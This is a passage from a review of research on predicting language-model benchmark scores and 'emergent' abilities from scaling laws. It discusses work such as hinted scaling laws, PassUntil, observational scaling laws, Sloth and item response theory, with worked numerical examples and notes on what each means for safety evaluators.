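| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 2% | 2% |
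| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The rest of the probability goes to other text the model could have written. The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller one does, so its loss on that answer is 2.53 rather than 3.22, yet it gets the question wrong. This could plausibly happen if a larger model has learned what kind of answer a question needs before learning which answer is right. If asked for the capital of Australia, a weak model might give little probability to any city, while a better one might give a lot to both Canberra and Sydney.

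Schaeffer and colleagues identified this mechanism in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (ICML 2025). Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they found that the statistical relation between compute and performance weakened with each step from log-probability to accuracy. They also studied how the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together as compute grows, and suggested that scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible.

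Averaging over many questions makes scores easier to predict. Krajewski and colleagues trained many models with a single recipe and compared accuracy on each benchmark with several intermediate measures, including loss and the log-probability of the correct answer. An S-curve explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy whichever measure they used. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' result, because a larger model can start getting some questions wrong as it starts getting others right, and these changes can offset each other. But the errors will not cancel if one change in the model affects many questions at once, as learning what kind of answer to give might.

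### How many tests follow a trend?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report the best-known sceptical result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined results on 46 tasks from another team's set of 104 models, which had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or jumped.

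The researchers sorted tasks by the shape of their trends and did not measure how far a forecast would have missed, so the 61% figure is not a failure rate for forecasts. They also counted an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, although the two-step method often assumes that shape. Some tasks that showed no trend in these models might show one in larger models. An average over tests can also follow a more regular trend than the individual tests do. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the team that trained the 104 models found that the logarithm of the error, averaged over tests, followed a nearly straight line against loss.

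To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure loss on some common text, and the choice of that text can change the conclusion. One comparison used models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large collections of text. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, the two groups followed the same trend between loss and score when the common text was C4. When the common text was computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage, changing the common text reversed which training collection looked better.

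Changes in the set-up mattered too. Lourie and colleagues show clearly different trends on three of the ten tasks that two research teams had both tested. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in one team's results and followed a clear scaling law in the other's, though the first team had used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one team's results because that team's models covered too narrow a range of loss. An evaluator who applied one team's law to the other's models could be badly wrong even if the calculations were correct.

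### Forecasting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, set out to challenge the view that test scores are unpredictable. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In place of the two-step method they proposed a single law, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

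−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose accuracy is 30% at 10^21 operations and 50% at 10^22. The left-hand side, −ln Q, falls from 1.20 to 0.69, a factor of 0.58. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.58 again, to 0.40, so the predicted accuracy at 10^23 operations is 67%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

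They fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more. The error averaged 2.0 points over the twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step primary-school mathematics problems. A version of the law with separate terms for model size and training data had an error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, more than any in the fit.

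In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the first step that grow in the second. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less well on average to begin with. A better-shaped curve in the second step might close some of the gap.

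The good results also depended on keeping the recipe and data mixture fixed, and on leaving out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because those runs made the fit unstable. Forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tests. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. All the results are for models straight after the main training run, before the further training that most released models receive.

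### When the small models all fail

The tests that matter most for safety are often ones that small models cannot do at all. The 2026 report on Delphi, by Will Held and the Marin community, has a 300-fold extrapolation in its title, but that extrapolation is for loss. The team predicted scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps, described in the notes to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score close to guessing, even while the probability they give to correct answers improves. The team therefore fitted the curve for the second step to other developers' models, some of which could already do the tests.

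van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried the same procedure on GSM8K without that outside help. With both curves fitted to Delphi's smaller models alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Borrowing other models avoids this, but only if someone has already released a model at least as good as the planned one. A developer at the frontier, or anyone worried about a dangerous ability that no existing model has, cannot count on that.

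Their own solution is to make the test easier by giving the models hints. In one version, they show a model the first part of a worked solution, and in another, the whole solution with some words hidden. Both leave out the final answer. In the third version, a stronger model, which they call the teacher, influences each token the weaker model writes. They can vary the size of the hint continuously in all three versions, from no hint to a large one.

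With hints, small models start to score. Without them, Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 operations got between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. A larger hint also had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers could fit one curve to both. In simplified form it is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁ log₁₀C + b₂H + b₃)))

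H is the size of the hint. If b₁ were 2 and b₂ were 10, raising the hint by 0.2 would help as much as multiplying training compute by ten. The small models' results with hints therefore show how the curve rises. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for the original test. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. With a teacher supplying the hints, a curve fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted this score to within three points. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across nine choices of which models to include, the forecasts with hints had an average error of 3.3 points. This accuracy required training several copies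 of most models from different random starting points. With only one copy at each level of compute, the average error was 10.2 points.

The researchers also tried the first two kinds of hint on families of released models, using AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models forecast that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, so the forecast was off by 88 points, while the forecast with hints was off by three. Over all the families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of hints, because the main results leave out cases in which every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has more information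 to fit. The released models are also less suitable than Delphi for fitting a scaling law, since their developers did not train each family as a ladder with one data recipe.

### Do the results conflict?

The table compares the main results. The compute gap is the compute used by the largest target model divided by the compute used by the largest model in the fit.

| Work | What it predicts | Models in the fit | Compute gap | Result |
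|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Shape of the trend on 46 tasks | 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters | No forecast | 18 tasks close to a straight line |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations | Up to 6.7 | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Marin Community | Loss | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 operations | About 300 | Error of 0.2% |
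| Lourie and colleagues, 2026 | Loss | 4 million to 34 million parameters | About 60 | Accurate with 256 combinations of settings, poor with 16 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Accuracy on GSM8K, with a teacher | 3 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations | 1,000 | Error of under 3 points |

Two of the hopeful results are about loss, so they do not contradict a claim about test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites the 39% figure with approval, and Lourie and Cho worked on both papers. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. This lets a developer choose the better of two designs by comparing their losses, but it does not help an evaluator who needs to know whether the next model will be able to write a working cyberattack.

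Krajewski and colleagues disagree with the sceptics about whether scores are predictable, but less than their opening claim suggests. They say their law holds for a fixed data mixture and above a threshold of compute, and Lourie and colleagues found that trends changed when the data or the set-up did. Which result is more useful depends on who is forecasting. A developer controls the training recipe and can use it to train a series of smaller models. If those models can already do part of a test, the developer can reasonably expect to predict a somewhat larger model's score to within a few points. An outside evaluator usually has a few finished models that different developers trained in different ways, which is closer to the situation the sceptics describe.

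The hinted forecasts are the best evidence that a score can be predicted when the small models fail almost completely. But the long-range result covers only one benchmark and one ladder. The researchers also made that forecast after the target model existed, whereas the Marin team registered its loss forecast in advance. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, which van Adrichem and colleagues expect will be harder to provide as models improve. For a long task such as breaking into a computer network, they suggest a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and leave the model to finish it. They have not yet tried this on safety evaluations.

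## Why do some abilities seem to appear suddenly?

When every small model fails a test, a larger model that passes it seems to have gained the ability all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* because the trend among smaller models does not predict them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers also use the word for any ability that developers did not deliberately train. The debate about forecasting, however, concerns sudden jumps.

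One of Wei and colleagues' curves shows scores on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design to GPT-3 and about five times Chinchilla's training compute, later scored well above chance. This showed that more scale could produce the ability without the design change GPT-3's developers had suggested.

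The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could bring such abilities to smaller models.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets a mark only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the mark with probability p^10. The table shows four invented models.

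| Accuracy on each step | Loss on each step (nats) | Average number of steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

The loss on each step falls by a factor of four or five from one row to the next. If that loss followed a power law in model size, the models would be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis of size. The loss falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers rises from almost nothing to 60% over two rows. On a test of 1,000 problems, the weakest model would probably score zero.

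Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when they required the whole answer to be right, but performance improved steadily when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance on the strict score. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough score.

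A broader check used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that another researcher had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match with a target answer or all-or-nothing marks on multiple-choice questions. This figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. But LaMDA's jumps also disappeared when its answers were rescored with a continuous measure, which is more direct evidence that the scoring rules produced them.

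The formula p^10 is only an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, errors on different steps are not really independent. For example, a model might know the right procedure for 80% of problems and get every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy on each step would be 0.80, but it would complete 80% of the problems rather than the 11% given by p^10. An evaluator therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

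### What remains after rescoring

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they could not predict from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that the lack of partial credit cannot explain jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Schaeffer and colleagues would answer that all-or-nothing marking hides progress there too, since the mark changes only when the model rates the correct option above the others.

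*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested that answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. The probability the models assigned to the correct option stayed at chance level before rising, much as accuracy did. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a late rise in a probability-based score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

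Du and colleagues' results also show how a continuous score can mislead. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for LaMDA, adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model getting better at picking the right answer. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score improved early but was no better than 0.75 until accuracy also began to rise. If some of LaMDA's smooth improvement came only from less confident guessing, it is weaker evidence against emergence than it seems.

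A jump may still matter even if rescoring removes it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a strict score and gradual under a finer one. For safety, the answer depends on what people do with the model. Snell and colleagues note that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome that matters is all-or-nothing. An intruder who needs ten steps to enter a network gets nothing from completing nine. In that intruder's hands, the invented models in the table go from useless to dangerous within two steps, however smoothly their loss falls. If the intruder can retry unnoticed, the models would become dangerous even sooner, because ten independent attempts with an 11% chance each succeed at least once 68% of the time.

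Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore bears more on whether testers can get advance warning of an ability than on how dangerous the ability is. If a sudden rise in fully correct answers comes from a gradual rise in accuracy on each step, testers can anticipate it by scoring the steps. But they have to know what the steps are, and some abilities may have no list of steps to score.

### Abilities that combine several skills

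A related account applies the same multiplication to skills instead of tokens. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) explores this idea with diffusion models, a type of image generator, on an artificial task. If a model must get an object's shape, colour and size right, and independently gets each right half the time, it will get all three right 12.5% of the time. If its accuracy on each improves to 90%, its accuracy on all three rises to 73%.

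In this case, finer scoring of the final product may not help much, because a tester has to examine each skill separately. This is why several research agendas propose breaking dangerous abilities into components. The account also suggests that surprises are likely in tasks that need many skills at once when one of them is still weak. A tester who measured every skill except the weak one would expect success too early, while testing only the final task would show no progress.

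### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues proposed plotting scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve datasets. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

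Loss explains why model size had become a poor predictor of these abilities. A model with 1.5 billion parameters crossed the threshold after training on enough text, while larger models trained on less text did not. Loss does not explain why the threshold exists. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are harder, which seems plausible, but difficulty alone would not predict that performance would stay flat and then rise.

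*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that thresholds of this kind could warn developers when to expect advanced reasoning or strategic planning. But researchers found the 2.2 threshold by watching models cross it, so they cannot know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. Because the threshold is a loss, it also does not carry over directly to models trained on different text.

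### Many small jumps beneath a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a mathematical form to the long-tail explanation of scaling laws, in which models learn common items first and rarer ones as they grow. They call the items quanta, suppose that a model either has each one or lacks it, and assume that usefulness follows a power law:

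p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of predictions that depend on the k-th quantum. A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on predictions that need any of the others. The shares of the unlearned quanta add up to a total proportional to n^−α, so the loss above its floor is too. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, which gives the familiar power law.

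Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit this account less well. In the Pythia family of open models, loss fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of about 0.083. Under the quanta model, a Pythia model ten times larger would have learned ten times as many skills but removed only about 17% of the remaining loss, so a small drop in loss could accompany many new abilities. But when Michaud and colleagues looked at single tokens, only some showed one sharp drop in loss. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes,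 which could mean that several quanta contribute to each.

Other theories of power laws differ on whether models learn skills one at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quanta model and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. This matters to evaluators because a sensitive test could detect early signs of a skill only if the model learns it gradually.

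### Differences between training runs

These accounts all assume that a given training recipe produces a given ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) question this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that could add the longer numbers and models that could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see something close to the most common result and may conclude that the ability requires a certain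 size. In this experiment, some much smaller models had also learned it.

The clusters remained under a continuous score, so the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. Models also needed more than one layer to learn to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them.

Training 80 large models from scratch to check this would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model. They replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored near zero because they did not produce a valid answer, while others scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above chance. This supports the account, but the copies shared most of their starting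 parameters and differed mainly in their ability to use the answer format. It is unclear how much independently trained frontier models would differ.

These results also conflict with the idea that loss determines ability. Across Zhao and colleagues' 80 copies, training loss formed a single smooth peak, while loss on MMLU questions formed clusters. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had equal scores, but they did not train copies with different seeds, so they could have missed such clusters. It is safer to forecast both the probability that a training run will produce an ability and the score if it does, because the average alone could describe a model that no training run is likely to produce.

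### Looking for very rare successes

One way to get early warning is to measure success rates that an ordinary test would round to zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method they called PassUntil. Each model answered the same question repeatedly until it had succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If a model needs 50,000 attempts for one success, its estimated success rate is 0.002%.

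The researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used the results to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. The success rates followed a law of the form −log(P) = c/N^α, where P is the success rate and N is the number of parameters. They fitted this law to the average over all questions and to each question separately. For questions that small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the correct answers to help with the fit. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis, and in Date Understanding, it has to work out a date from a short text.

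| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, trained on code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, trained on code and general text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, trained on code and general text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

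The nearly perfect forecast in the first row was probably partly luck, since the same method was 19% too high on Emoji Movie. The forecasts also covered a short range, as the largest model used about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest, assuming training data grew in proportion to model size. Still, PassUntil forecast a success rate of a quarter of one percent to within 20%, and an ordinary test of a few hundred questions could easily have missed a rate that low.

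The method was less successful on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On three of them, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, performance improved faster than the law predicts as models grew. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that a chain of steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the law, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall performance. When a task requires several skills, improvement can look sudden on an ordinary graph, but this does not explain the acceleration on these five tasks.

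Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model contains more than one mechanism for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but curves with more adjustable constants usually do, and the team calls its own check superficial. If the team is right, early successes may come from one mechanism and be of little use for predicting how the later one will perform.

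PassUntil also needs an automatic way to check answers. It does not work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide rare real successes. Making 100,000 attempts would be impractical for a task that takes an AI agent several hours.

### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to make the ability appear earlier. Scores began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, than they did without fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, they began to rise at a still higher loss. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

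For the test they used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to versions of the smallest model saved at different points in training, nearly all of which were at chance or close to it, and checked it against the two larger ones. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. By leaving out the later versions of the small model, they measured how far ahead the method worked:

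| Benchmark | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the largest model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The margin of 0.1 nats is generous, because it roughly equals the whole gain from the tenfold larger model in the earlier Chinchilla example. Many of the errors were much smaller, but a forecast that barely met the standard could have an error equivalent to a large factor in compute.

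Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost never solved. They forecast that Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because they had no Llama 2 model of that size.

As with other further training, it is unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has or speeds up learning it. The method also needs training examples of the task, so using it on a dangerous ability would mean teaching a model that ability. Snell and colleagues add that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models hints, which serve a similar purpose without changing the model.

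### Signs inside the model

The model's internal workings provide a different kind of warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. If "Ms Okoro" occurs once and "Ms" occurs again, a model capable of induction will predict "Okoro" next. Earlier research showed that this ability depends on a previous-token head, a component that passes each token information about the one before it.

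The researchers trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when the previous-token head formed and when induction appeared in each. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the same order as they formed the head (rank correlation 0.977). The head formed a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of training. A forecast based on the settings alone would have predicted the same step for all 30 models. This suggests that some of the variation between seeds can be predicted by looking inside the model during training.

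They also tried to make their warning sign fail. They designed an artificial language in which information about the previous token was useful on its own, and prevented ten models from acquiring induction. The previous-token head, their warning sign, formed in all ten, giving a false alarm each time. A stricter rule, which also required other parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms in either type of language. But devising such a rule requires already knowing how the ability works, and so far researchers have done this only for simple abilities in small models.

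## Can models from different developers be placed on one scale of ability?

Most of the forecasts described so far came from people who could train their own series of models. Outside evaluators usually have to work with finished models. Each developer typically releases these in only three to five sizes, and the developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training compute. Even published figures are hard to compare, because better data or methods can make one company's model more capable than another's trained with the same compute.

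An evaluator could avoid this problem by using a scale of ability that means the same thing for every developer's models. Researchers have tried to build one from benchmark scores, answers to individual questions, and the time people take to complete tasks.

### A few factors behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used this pattern to build scaling laws without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at different sizes with a similar recipe.

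They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. One sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation. A second sum reflecting reasoning and a third reflecting programming brought the total to about 97%, so three numbers can summarize a model's results on eight tests with little loss.

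Two relations turn these numbers into a scaling law:

S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βS + α)))

S is the model's position on the factors, and C is its training compute. θ and ν differ between families, because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. β and α are the same for every family, so two models with equal S should get equal scores on a new test, whoever trained them. Within families, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the main factor.

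Suppose that, for the main factor, family A follows S = log₁₀C − 22 and family B follows S = log₁₀C − 21.5. With 10^23 operations, A's model reaches 1.0 and B's reaches 1.5. Family A would need about 3.2 × 10^23 operations to match B's model, and this figure is the "A-equivalent" compute of B's model. Ruan and colleagues use Meta's open Llama 2 family as the reference and express another model's ability as the number of operations Llama 2 would need to match it. This works even if the model's developer hasn't published a compute figure.

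To test the method, they fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10^22 operations) and predicted the scores of the 30 others. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. With this many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves, and the factors predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. On the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than a test on models that already existed.

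They made a similar forecast for agents, using two collections of multi-step tasks. They left out the best tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection, GPT-4 alone on the other) and closely predicted those models' results from the results of weaker ones. With only one or two models to predict on each collection, the evidence is encouraging but thin. Both forecasts relied heavily on programming scores.

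These forecasts rely on the target model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. An institute can use them to identify which finished models are worth an expensive test, which is one of the things Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025. By themselves, the forecasts can't predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform.

### Forecasting a larger member of the family

Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to forecast such models. They assume that a few hidden skills drive all benchmark scores, and that each skill grows according to:

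skill = family level + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N)(log D)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The family level accounts for what is particular to the developer, such as the quality of its data. The three β values are the same for all families, so one small model is enough to place a new family on the curve. The last term allows extra parameters to help more when a model is trained on more text.

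The *Sloth* paper fitted its method to 30 model families and twelve benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that ran in two versions. For each test family, it used only the smallest model to predict the larger ones. On average, the errors were similar to or lower than those of simpler methods, but they varied a good deal between families. On the leaderboard's first version, one compute curve for all developers missed the larger models of Yi-1.5, a Chinese open family, by an average of 11.0 percentage points. Giving Yi-1.5 its own starting level cut the error to 2.3 points, and the version of *Sloth* with four skills cut it to 2.1, so nearly all the gain came from having seen one member of the family. For another family, BLOOM, the corresponding errors were 5.3, 4.4 and 2.2 points, so the hidden skills did help there. For DeepSeek-Coder, which specialises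 in programming, *Sloth* missed by 10.2 points and the simpler curve with its own starting level by 6.9, perhaps because slopes estimated mostly from general-purpose models don't suit a specialist.

Polo and colleagues named three skills: reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. In their fit, reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and the amount of training text. For a budget of 10^21 operations, they calculated that the best model for reasoning would have 930 million parameters and be trained on 180 billion tokens, while the best one for knowledge would have 160 million parameters and be trained on about a trillion tokens. These figures are not a reliable guide for training, because the calculation was limited to the range of model sizes and amounts of text in the data, and both answers lie at the edge of that range.

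The names of the skills are also partly a matter of choice. Any set of skills can be rotated into another that gives exactly the same predictions, and Polo and colleagues picked the rotation that was easiest to interpret. When they allowed two skills instead of three, instruction following merged with the others, and with four, their interpretation of it no longer held. Forecasters who need only the scores can ignore this, but it matters for claims about a particular skill, such as that a model's reasoning has doubled.

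### The upper edge of what models achieve

When many people fine-tune the same base model, the most capable result can matter more for safety than the average one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore estimates, for each amount of training compute, the score that 98% of further-trained models do not exceed. It covers about 5,000 models with existing results and more than 2,000 that the researchers tested themselves, on six benchmarks.

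The edge is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, intended to have 98% of models below it. At 10^24 operations, it lies at 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and at 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics. To test how well the curve holds over time, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. The share differed from 98% by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line, which does not vary with compute. The test covered only the range of compute seen in the earlier period, so it does not show how well the curves extend to bigger models.

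On four of the six benchmarks, the edge stayed roughly where it was, but in mathematics it kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated edge on the MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data, in 2022, to 94% at the end, in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, and for that amount of compute the other fit gives 54% on MATH. The 94% and 54% figures come from different fits, but the gap between them suggests how quickly a compute-based limit can go out of date when training methods improve. A rule that exempts models below some amount of compute has the same weakness.

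### Measuring ability and difficulty together

A benchmark score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the model's ability. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the two. In its common form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and a question's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and when they are equal the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The remaining quantity, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Here are two invented questions, both with a difficulty of 1.

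| Ability of the model | Chance of a correct answer, a = 1.5 | Chance of a correct answer, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 62% |

A correct answer to the sharper question is much better evidence of a strong model. The formula can also be used to compare models that took different tests. A model that gets 73% on questions with a = 1 and a difficulty of −1 has an ability of 0. A model that gets 50% on questions with a difficulty of 2 has an ability of 2, even though its score is lower.

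Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combined this formula with the assumption that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Their data covered 6,612 saved versions of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text, and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated the questions' difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they asked only 50 questions per benchmark (500 in all, or about 1.3% of the total), choosing each question to be as informative as possible given the earlier answers.

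They scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, which carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark. In a simulation of the simplest version of the theory, two test-takers were enough to estimate the questions' difficulty from probabilities, whereas right-or-wrong marks required at least 64.

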